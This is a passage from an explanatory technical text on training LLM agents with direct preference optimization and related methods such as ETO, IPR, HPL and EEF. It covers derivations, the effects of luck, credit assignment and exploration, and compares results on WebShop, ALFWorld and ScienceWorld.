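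Without such an expert, a model can produce its own examples. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a new method, Paprika, to train Llama-3.1-8B on ten groups of tasks that require gathering information, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship and a murder mystery. The model attempted each task many times with fairly random sampling. Tajwar and colleagues then used SFT on good attempts and preference training on pairs of better and worse ones. With about 22,500 runs in total, the average success rate rose by 47% relative to its starting value. The model also improved on groups of tasks left out of training, which suggests that it had learned something general about gathering information.

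Paprika is good evidence that a language model can learn to explore from a mixture of imitation and preferences, but weaker evidence that the preferences were responsible. The tasks rewarded asking good questions, the model had no privileged expert to copy, and random sampling supplied variety, all of which would also have helped SFT on the successful attempts. The preference stage adds training on failed attempts, which SFT discards.

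## How does preference training learn from failed attempts?

Preference training can learn from a failed attempt without an expert's correction, because it requires only a judgment that one attempt went worse than another. Its most common form for agents is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They derived it for single written answers, and the derivation needs an extra condition when tools respond during an attempt.

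### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Suppose a model writes one response $y$ to an instruction $u$ and receives a reward $r(u,y)$. Reinforcement learning from preferences usually looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid u)}\big[r(u,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid u)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid u)\big)$$

The KL divergence penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the clone, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

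$$\pi^*(y\mid u) = \frac{1}{Z(u)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid u)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(u,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward. The normalising term $Z(u)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a clone buys the right version of a product in 20% of its runs, for a reward of 1, and the wrong version in the other 80%, for a reward of 0.5. The best policy buys the right version in 97% of runs with $\beta = 0.1$, but in only 29% with $\beta = 1$. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, so does the best policy, whatever the reward.

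Computing $Z(u)$ would require a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(u,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid u)} + \beta\log Z(u)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, gives the probability that a better response $y^w$ beats a worse one $y^l$ as $\sigma(r(u,y^w) - r(u,y^l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both responses answer the same instruction, so $\beta\log Z(u)$ cancels in the subtraction. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss for a pair:

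$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w\mid u)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l\mid u)}\right]$$

The margin $m$ compares how much the two responses have changed in log-probability since the start of training. Computing it requires four probabilities, two from the model and two from its frozen copy, but no separate reward model.

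Agent data fit the Bradley–Terry model poorly. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. With those scores, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the correct attempt wins 73% of comparisons, but in their data it wins every time. No finite margin fits these labels exactly, because a larger $m$ always lowers the loss. The penalty $\beta$ therefore holds the policy near the reference less firmly than the derivation suggests, and developers also rely on small learning rates and early stopping. Xiong and colleagues tested their models every 50 steps and typically found the best one after 150 to 600 steps.

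### What one update does to each attempt

For a single pair, gradient descent moves the model's weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^w\mid u) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^l\mid u)\big]$$

The first gradient raises the probability of the better response, and the second lowers the probability of the worse one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start, when the model and the reference are identical. It falls to 0.27 when the margin $m$ reaches 1 and rises to 0.73 at −1, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. In the original experiments, a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

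The model can still favour the failed attempt when the margin is positive. If the clone was 3,000 times more likely to produce the failure than the better attempt, a margin of 0.5 with $\beta = 0.1$ leaves the failure about 20 times more likely.

Lowering the probability of failed attempts matters because they have so much in common with successful ones. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on school mathematics problems. When they used SFT on correct solutions only, the probability of incorrect solutions also rose and ended close to that of correct ones. A loss that included the incorrect solutions separated the two probabilities. SFT could easily make an agent's failures more likely in the same way, because successful and failed runs use the same tools, the same command format and often the same first few actions.

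### Many turns and the role of luck

When an agent uses tools, the probability of an attempt $\tau$ also depends on the environment:

$$P_\pi(\tau\mid u) = \prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(o_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The environment's probabilities are the same for the trained policy and the reference, so they cancel in the ratio. What remains is a sum over the agent's own actions:

$$m = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)} \;-\; \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}$$

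In code, this means excluding tool output from the loss, as in behavioral cloning. When Xiong and colleagues included it, all four of their models did worse.

This cancellation makes the loss easy to compute, but it doesn't prove that the loss leads to the best policy. For the best policy, Xiong and colleagues show that an attempt's total reward $R(\tau)$ satisfies

$$R(\tau) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)$$

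Here $V(s)$ is the most the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, after subtracting the penalty. $V(s_1)$ cancels because both attempts start from the same instruction. The last sum measures luck, or how much better each new state turned out than the agent could have expected when it acted. If the environment is deterministic, every term in that sum is zero and DPO is exact. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat each token as an action and reach the same result, because adding a token to a text is deterministic.

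If the environment isn't deterministic, DPO can reinforce or discourage an agent's actions because of results that were due to luck. Suppose an agent can use either of two search services. Service A always leads to a score of 0.6. Service B leads to a score of 1.0 in 55% of runs and zero in the rest, for an average of 0.55. A is the better choice because its average is higher, but B scores higher in 55% of comparisons. If developers always mark the higher-scoring run as preferred, DPO will train the agent to favour B, and collecting more pairs won't change that.

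Running code usually meets the condition, because the same program gives the same output. A conversation with a customer doesn't, and neither does a simulator that hides something from the agent, even if nothing in it is random. In the example of the mug in one of four cupboards, an attempt that happens to open the right cupboard first beats one that doesn't, so training makes the agent more likely to open that cupboard first. If the mug is in each cupboard equally often, these changes largely cancel out over many tasks, but they still add noise.

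Xiong and colleagues show that, with 90% probability, the luck term is no larger than four times the square root of the summed variances of the individual steps. Long tasks with many chancy steps are therefore the most affected by luck. They suggest training a second network to estimate $V$ and using it to correct the margin for luck, but leave this to future work. Adding this network would also remove much of what makes DPO simpler than reinforcement learning.

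### Attempts of different lengths

In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection, arguing that the normalising term depends on the current state and therefore doesn't cancel over many turns. Their method, DMPO, changes the penalty to compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, rather than their action probabilities in each state. That leaves one normalising constant for the whole task.

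A 15-step attempt would still contain this constant more often than a 5-step one, so Shi and colleagues also divide each attempt's reward by its length, with later steps discounted. The result is the margin above with each step's log-ratio multiplied by

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{\,t-1}\left(1-\gamma^{\,T-t+1}\right)}{1-\gamma^{\,T}}$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Early actions get more weight because they affect the probability of reaching every later state. For a five-step attempt, the weights are:

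| $\gamma$ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Close to 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

DMPO doesn't fully solve the problem of luck. The environment's probabilities cancel here too, but Shi and colleagues call their loss an approximation because there may be no policy that can produce the ideal pattern of visits. For example, that pattern could include more lucky tool responses, which an agent can't choose.

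The DMPO paper's objection to plain DPO is too strong for deterministic environments. In these environments, the values of intermediate states cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the value of the first state, which the attempts share. This holds for attempts of any length. DPO therefore has the better theoretical justification here, and the reasons to use DMPO are mostly practical.

Failed attempts often run long because the agent repeats itself. If a failed attempt has 1,000 action tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, lowering each token's log-probability by 0.01 produces a margin of 1. The loss then falls by more than half, even if the probability of the better attempt hasn't changed. Shi and colleagues found that plain DPO deteriorated as the failed attempts got longer, while DMPO was much less affected. When the failures contained repeated actions or meaningless words, smaller values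 of $\gamma$ worked best, since they reduce the weight of the later steps.

### Which action gets the blame?

A pair of whole trajectories has one label that covers every step. In the two WebShop runs from the first section, the successful agent selected the "3pcs" option before buying and the cloned agent didn't. If the text of their first two steps was identical, those steps contribute equally to both sums and cancel. Training then raises the probability of selecting the option and lowers the probability of buying right away, which is what a developer would want. But if the agents worded their searches differently, their histories differ from the first step and nothing cancels. Training then also makes the failed run's search less likely, even if nothing was wrong with it.

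Over many pairs, such errors may average out, because harmless actions also appear in successful runs. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that DPO can in principle represent any reward for individual tokens, although it is trained on labels only for whole responses. In one example, they took a summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. Both errors stood out in a DPO-trained model's log-ratios. This is encouraging, but the example is hand-picked, and the researchers call for larger tests. It is also a short text, whereas an agent's mistake may do no visible damage until ten steps later. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) still describes trajectory-level DPO as coarse supervision for multi-turn tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists variants that compare key segments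 or groups of related actions instead.

The alternative is to compare two single actions in the same state, so it is clear which action the label refers to. One way to establish which action is better is to finish the task several times from each and compare the scores, but this takes many runs. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) looks for the point where two recorded runs diverge and keeps pairs of actions that pass a correctness check. This produced 161 pairs.

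*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) builds preference pairs without executing the student's actions, so training needs no environment. At a state from an expert's run, it samples four actions from the student and removes any that match the expert's. It then trains the student to prefer the expert's action to the most likely remaining one. However, this treats every valid action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. If the expert opened cupboard 2 and the student would have opened cupboard 3, training penalises the student for an equally good guess.

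The two kinds of pair also cover different states. A whole failed run includes the states that followed the agent's mistake, but DPO can only discourage what the agent did there. For example, the agent becomes less likely to give up after finding a cupboard empty, but the pair doesn't show that opening another cupboard would have worked. DAgger's expert labels supply that information. A pair can supply it too if the better attempt also came from the agent and included a recovery.

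Chen and Yuille's pairs all come from states the expert visited. The data never includes the state that would have followed the student's wrong action, so their method doesn't directly address covariate shift. They partly compensate by inserting an earlier mistake and its correction into some of the histories.

### When the better attempt becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.693, and three very different outcomes all reduce it to 0.313:

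| Change for the better attempt | Change for the worse attempt | Loss | Probability of the better attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5 | 0.313 | about 148 times higher |
| 0 | −10 | 0.313 | unchanged |
| −2 | −12 | 0.313 | about 7 times lower |

In the last row, the margin is $0.1 \times (-2 + 12) = 1$, the same as in the other rows. The model has become much less likely to produce the failure, but also less likely to produce the success.

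Direct preference optimization (DPO) often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports this on test data as well as training data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) both note that nothing in the loss rules it out. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for both probabilities to approach zero.

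Some decline is normal after cloning. Suppose the reference policy has learned to produce the preferred attempts with exactly the right probabilities. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out that the average change in their log-probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid u)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

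A model cloned from the preferred attempts already fits them as well as possible, so any further change makes them less likely on average. Song and colleagues' method comes close to this situation because it clones the expert's runs and then uses the same runs as the preferred attempt in each pair. When Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, the likelihood of the preferred responses stayed above its starting level.

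Whether the decline does harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. A run can become seven times less likely just because the model now phrases the reasoning behind its actions differently. If the probability moves to invalid commands instead, the agent gets worse.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, show that preference training can even shift probability to the opposite of the preferred response. They trained models on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, a small language model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. They attribute this to the direction in which direct preference optimization (DPO) moves the model's internal state. A language model represents each word it can output as a list of numbers, and that direction is the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's.

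In an invented example, the first number represents agreement and the second emphasis, with "No" at $(-1, 1)$, "Never" at $(-1, 2)$ and "Yes" at $(1, 0)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(0, -1)$. The agreement values cancel, so training only teaches the model to be less emphatic. Each unit moved in this direction lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and of "No" by 1, and leaves "Yes" unchanged. If the model started at 85% "No", 5% "Never" and 10% "Yes", four units would leave it at 13% "No" and 87% "Yes". The loss would have fallen throughout, because "No" became more likely relative to "Never".

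For longer responses, Razin and colleagues found that the decline was worst when the model's internal representations of the two responses were similar. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other didn't predict it. In the most affected pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. Failed agent runs that go in circles could therefore be a particular risk, although the experiments covered chat responses, not agents.

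Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the preference pairs, both responses were refusals, so the training often lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another.

The usual remedy is to add an SFT term for the better attempt:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y^w|}\log\pi_\theta(y^w\mid u)$$

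where $|y^w|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ sets the term's weight. This breaks the tie between the three rows of the table in favour of the first. It also keeps working after DPO's own push has faded. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a 200-token attempt, DPO's direct push on the better attempt is ten times stronger than the SFT term's at the start, but weaker once the margin passes about 2.9.

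Pang and colleagues reached 73.1% on GSM8K after one round with this SFT term and 61.8% without it. Running SFT first and then plain DPO gave only 60.3%. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same loss and also reports better results than with plain DPO. In the refusal experiments, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusal rate, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised the rate further.

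Evidence from tool-using agents is mixed. Xiong and colleagues found that the term helped a model trained with only 100 steps of SFT but hurt one trained with three full passes through the data. At one point in the final round, the better attempts had an average log-probability of −126 with the term and −166 without it, yet the model trained without it solved more problems. They suspect that the term narrows what the model tries, which would hurt later rounds. Tang compared 16 DPO configurations for tool use and found that the most useful sign of a good model was whether the preferred actions had become more likely than under the reference policy. Falling likelihood therefore looks like a reason to test a model carefully, but it isn't proof that training has failed.

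Xiong and colleagues also found that the model's reasoning collapsed within a few steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, whereas rates of $2\times10^{-7}$ and $4\times10^{-7}$ worked when the models generated their own attempts. Their explanation is that once a rejected attempt has become very unlikely, its gradient dominates, and training mostly makes failures less likely without reinforcing successes.

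An SFT term can also make it unclear what the preferences contribute. Chen and Yuille add one and show, in a simplified analysis, that it initially pushes in the same direction as DPO. In that analysis, the SFT term has weight $\lambda$ and the DPO term has weight $\beta/2$. With their settings of $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.008$, the SFT term would supply over 99% of the first update.

### The loss does not explore

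The DPO loss works the same way whether the attempts come from the agent, a stronger model or an old log file. Any exploration during training happens when someone collects the attempts.

| Method | Source of the better half | Source of the worse half | Does the agent reach new states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO recipe | Reference policy | Reference policy | Yes, but only before training |
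| Song and colleagues | Usually the expert | The agent | Yes, in the worse half |
| Chen and colleagues, on ToolBench | ChatGPT's search | ChatGPT's search | No |
| Xiong and colleagues | Current or previous agent | Current or previous agent | Yes, in both halves |
| Chen and Yuille | The expert | The agent, without executing the action | No |

All of these methods use DPO or a close variant, but only some have the agent explore. The source of the attempts can affect what DPO learns, even with unlimited data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how DPO's best policy depends on the preferences, the reference policy and the distribution that generated the pairs. That distribution would make no difference if the Bradley–Terry model described the preferences perfectly and the pairs covered every response, but agent data rarely meet either condition.

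Pang and colleagues tested whether new attempts help. One round of training gave 73.1% accuracy, and doubling the number of pairs from the original model raised this to 74.8%. A second round, using new pairs generated by the updated model, raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.0%. The loss function was the same in each case, so most of the second round's gain came from updating the model and collecting new attempts, not from having more pairs. However, the model wrote its solutions without tools, so it had no environment to explore.

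Including attempts from an earlier version of the agent can help. Xiong and colleagues sampled 30 attempts per problem in each round, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous round's. This mix scored 51.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 49.5% when all 30 came from the current model. As training went on, the share of correct attempts rose from 47% to 76% and the attempts became more alike, which left less to compare. Sampling six attempts per problem gave usable coverage of 60% of the problems, while sampling 30 covered 92.5%.

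Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggest that DPO on whole trajectories "could learn optimal exploration behaviour", meaning exploration at run time. This is plausible if the agent already explores in some of its attempts, because DPO can then make exploring more common.

Xiong and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their preference-trained models were clearly better than the clone when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the clone did about as well when each had more than 16 attempts and needed only one correct answer. Preference training had made good solutions more frequent but added few that the clone couldn't find by trying repeatedly.

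## What happened when agents were trained on pairs of whole trajectories?

Several later methods for training agents on preferences build on exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), which Song and colleagues published in 2024. ETO beat cloning on all three of their benchmarks. Later tests showed smaller gains and sometimes losses. In one test, agents took fewer search actions after ETO than after cloning.

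### How ETO works

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023. Training has five steps:

1. Clone the expert through SFT on its recorded runs.
2. Let the clone attempt every training task once.
3. Pair each attempt with the expert's run on the same task and mark the one with the higher reward as better. Discard ties, including tasks that both completed.
4. Train on the pairs with DPO, using the agent from the start of the round as the reference policy.
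5. Go back to step 2 with the new agent.

Unlike in DAgger, the expert does nothing after step 1, so the expert trajectory in each pair doesn't show how to recover from the agent's mistakes.

The agent practises only on tasks whose solutions it has already copied. This guarantees a good run for every pair but limits the number and variety of failures. ALFWorld, the household simulation, has 3,321 training tasks. If the clone failed these as often as it failed test tasks in familiar rooms, one round would yield about 1,330 pairs. The real number was probably lower because the clone had trained on the solutions.

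### ETO against cloning

Song and colleagues compared ETO with three other ways of improving on the clone. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) adds the clone's successful attempts to the expert runs and repeats SFT. PPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the agent directly from the rewards of its attempts. "Best of ten" keeps the clone's highest-scoring run out of ten, with no further training. The table gives average rewards, multiplied by 100. In ScienceWorld, an unseen task might be to boil lead when the training tasks involved boiling water.

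| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Best of ten | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

Song and colleagues conclude from the RFT scores that comparing failures with expert runs is essential. But every task the clone completed already had a good expert run in the data, so many of the runs RFT added may have been near-copies of those.

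The PPO scores are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Song and colleagues attribute the low scores to unstable training, which they say ALFWorld's reward makes worse because it is always 0 or 1. Later algorithms score far higher on ALFWorld. *DPEPO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.8% on unseen tasks with a newer 7-billion-parameter model.

The clone's best-of-ten scores are surprisingly low. On seen ALFWorld tasks, taking the best of ten attempts raised its score only from 60.0 to 62.1, yet an agent with an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt would almost never fail all ten. On most tasks, all ten attempts must have ended the same way, which fits the concern that cloning leaves an agent with little variety. A single ETO attempt beat the clone's best of ten in every column. So ETO did more than make the clone's occasional successes more frequent,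 although the new behaviour could have come from the expert runs in the pairs rather than from the agent's own discoveries.

ETO's largest gain was 12 points, on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with 241 test tasks the standard error of this difference can't exceed about 4.4 points if the two agents' results are independent. Scores also rose with two other models, from 57.6 to 68.6 with Llama-2-13B and from 52.2 to 62.5 with Mistral-7B. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of test tasks.

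However, the agent's completion rate on these tasks rose much less, from 73.5% to 78.2%. ScienceWorld gives partial credit for subgoals, and it can count a run as successful even if the score is below the maximum. Even if every additional success had turned a score of 0 into a perfect one, this would account for only 4.7 of the 12 points. The rest must come from more partial credit. In WebShop, the share of perfect purchases rose from 33.0% to 37.5%, or nine more tasks out of 200.

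### How certain is the ALFWorld gain?

On ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks, the clone solved 90 and the ETO agent 97. If the two agents had faced separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.672\times 0.328}{134}+\frac{0.724\times 0.276}{134}}\approx 0.056$$

The 5.2-point gain is slightly smaller than one standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +16 points.

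Both agents faced the same tasks, which can make the comparison more precise, depending on the tasks where their results differed. If the ETO agent solved seven tasks that the clone failed and failed none that the clone solved, an exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.016. If those counts were nine and two, the p-value is 0.065. The gain passes the usual 5% threshold only if the ETO agent failed at most one task that the clone solved, and the published totals are not enough to tell whether it did.

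The evidence for a gain looks stronger when the 140 seen tasks are included. The clone solved 174 of all 274 tasks and the ETO agent solved 193, a difference of 6.9 percentage points with a standard error of 4.0, again assuming separate samples. None of these calculations includes the randomness of training, which can change the score when developers train again with the same method.

### Where the gains stop

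In WebShop and ScienceWorld, the agent improved for two rounds and started to decline in the third. In ALFWorld, it improved only in the first round, and after the second and third it did worse than the clone. The main results use the round where the score peaked in each environment. If Song and colleagues chose those rounds by looking at test scores, the results are somewhat inflated.

The researchers attribute the decline to overfitting, because the expert runs and training tasks stay the same in every round. The changing reference policy may also contribute. The DPO loss penalises changes relative to the agent that began each round, so it doesn't directly penalise the third agent for drifting from the original clone.

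ETO also failed without cloning. In one WebShop experiment, the untuned Llama model attempted each task several times, and pairs of its better and worse attempts replaced the expert runs.

| Training without expert runs | Average reward in WebShop |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| ETO | 12.5 |
| RFT | 48.4 |
| RFT, then ETO | 51.2 |

Fine-tuning on the model's own best attempts (RFT) raised the score by 30.5 points, and preference training (ETO) added 2.8 more. Preference training alone made the model worse. DPO may have had few good attempts to learn from, because the untuned model rarely shopped competently, or it may have made the better attempts less likely along with the worse ones. The experiment doesn't test either explanation. RFT and ETO together still scored well below the 63.1 from cloning the expert.

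Another WebShop experiment compared single actions instead of whole runs. The agent took over at some step of an expert run, and the final reward determined whether its action or the expert's was treated as better. With ETO's usual settings, the agent's score fell to 8.3. A learning rate ten times lower and a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy brought it back to 62.8, about the same as the clone's. Mixing single-action and whole-run pairs gave 64.3, compared with 67.4 for whole runs alone. Song and colleagues suspect that the final reward is too unreliable a measure of a single action.

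### Comparing parts of a run

Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, tried to fix this with a better estimate of each action's value. (A different Xiong and colleagues trained the mathematics agents in the previous section.) Their method, IPR, also lets the agent take over at each step of an expert run. The original clone then finishes the task five times from the agent's action and five times from the expert's, and each action's score is the average reward over its five runs.

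If the expert's action scores higher by a set margin and the agent's run also ended with a lower reward, the remainders of the two runs form a pair. They share their history up to that point, so the label no longer marks the agent's harmless earlier steps as worse, but it still covers every later step. Training combines these pairs with ETO's whole-run pairs and an SFT term on the better runs.

Five completions give a rough estimate. If two actions in ALFWorld each lead to success half the time, the expert's action will still appear better by more than IPR's margin of 0.5 in about 5% of comparisons. In WebShop, Xiong and colleagues checked the estimates against hand-written scoring rules and found that up to 82% of the pairs were in the right order.

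IPR outscored ETO by 71.3 to 67.4 in WebShop and by 61.3 to 57.2 in InterCodeSQL, where agents query databases. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, it led by 74.7 to 72.4, a difference of about three tasks. Training IPR for WebShop took 5.3 hours, compared with 2.5 for ETO and 1 for SFT. The scores for ETO, RFT and PPO in WebShop and ALFWorld match the 2024 results to the decimal, although this study used fewer training tasks. Xiong and colleagues therefore seem to have reused the old results, which makes the comparison with IPR less direct. They also report each method's best round. IPR peaked in round three or four and then declined, much as ETO had.

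They then removed one part of the loss at a time:

| Training | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| IPR without the SFT term | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |
| IPR without pairs from single steps | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| IPR without whole-run pairs | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| Full IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |

Removing the SFT term hurt performance the most, and the agent then scored below its behavior-cloned version on two of the three benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to DPO controlling only the difference between two runs, while these tasks have few correct actions. At least with this method, preference learning helped only when combined with continued imitation.

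*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) also compares runs by sub-task, a scale between single steps and whole trajectories. Getting an apple out of a closed fridge, for example, takes several actions that are of little use separately. In hierarchical preference learning (HPL), the paper's method, GPT-4o divides each expert run into such sub-tasks. The clone produces an alternative of the same length for each one, and HPL estimates the value of each version from five completions. Training uses pairs at all three scales plus the cloning loss. It starts with short sub-tasks where one version is clearly better, then adds longer sub-tasks and pairs that are closer in value. The clone collects all the data before preference training starts, so the improved agent never explores.

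The study also reran the older methods on newer models and trained each one three times. The table gives average success rates for Qwen2.5-7B and, for unseen ALFWorld tasks, the standard deviation across training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop | InterCodeSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.6% | 73.6% ± 3.1 | 31.8% | 65.2% |
| RFT | 71.4% | 72.6% ± 3.0 | 33.5% | 66.3% |
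| ETO | 72.6% | 77.9% ± 2.4 | 33.2% | 67.0% |
| IPR | 73.1% | 78.1% ± 3.8 | 33.7% | 67.2% |
| HPL | 82.6% | 84.1% ± 2.3 | 35.2% | 68.5% |

These repeated runs are better evidence for ETO than the original ALFWorld test. ETO beat cloning in every column, but it clearly beat RFT only on unseen ALFWorld tasks and scored slightly below it in WebShop. IPR's advantage over ETO almost disappeared. Results also vary between research groups. *DPEPO* lists ETO at 74.2% on unseen ALFWorld tasks with the same base model, nearly four points lower than in these runs.

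HPL's lead in ALFWorld is large compared with the variation between training runs. Leaving out the sub-task pairs hurt HPL more than leaving out either of the other kinds of pairs. Dividing runs wherever the clone's next action became uncertain scored 83.3% on unseen ALFWorld tasks, almost as well as dividing them with GPT-4o. But HPL also runs the clone five times for each version of every sub-task, so some of its advantage over ETO could come from using much more experience.

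By 2026, Chen and Yuille had gone to the other extreme, comparing single actions that the agent never carries out.

### Learning from the expert's failures

Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, looked for useful actions in the expert's failed runs, which most of these methods discard. Their expert, GPT-4, solved only about 35% of the WebShop training tasks. Cloning its successes therefore gives an agent no examples for the hardest tasks, and RFT adds mostly easy ones. GPT-4's failed runs often contained sensible steps, such as moving to the next page of search results when nothing on the first page fitted the request.

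Their method, EEF, places the agent at five evenly spaced points in each expert run and lets it finish from there. If the agent fails from the beginning but succeeds from a later point, EEF treats the expert's actions up to that point as helpful and trains the agent to imitate them. If the agent succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between. EEF then looks for a successful continuation that starts after the mistake and trains the agent only on that recovery. Each point gets one attempt per round, so some labels will be wrong by chance. The training is ordinary SFT with no preference pairs.

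| Training of Llama-3-8B | WebShop, 11,338 expert runs | WebShop, 2,835 expert runs | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on successful expert runs | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| ETO | 42.0% | 37.8% | 57.5% |
| RFT | 52.0% | 38.8% | 61.5% |
| RFT with six attempts per task | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| EEF | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |

ETO succeeded at fewer tasks than plain cloning in all three tests. The gaps of 1.8 to 4.4 points suggest that ETO's advantage depends on the set-up, but they come from single scores, so they don't establish that ETO harms performance. Lan and colleagues used a newer model and a different set of expert runs, and they made ScienceWorld harder by not letting agents teleport between rooms.

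EEF makes six attempts per task in each round, compared with one for ETO. The extra attempts alone don't explain its lead, since RFT with six attempts did worse. Adding failed and successful runs by the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo raised EEF's WebShop score further, from 58.4% to 62.0% with the larger data set. An agent can therefore learn from failures without preference training, if developers can identify which parts of a failed run are worth copying.

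### Did the agents explore better?

A higher reward doesn't show that an agent searches better, since the agent may know more about where things usually are or make fewer mistakes once it has found them. Parts of the ETO study's environments also required little searching. Its ScienceWorld instructions list every room, allow the agent to teleport to any of them in one step, and state that all containers are already open. In the frog-egg example from the first section, the agent reached the egg by teleporting outside and looking around once. Switching rooms after finding nothing is better than looking around the same room twice, but this is a single example.

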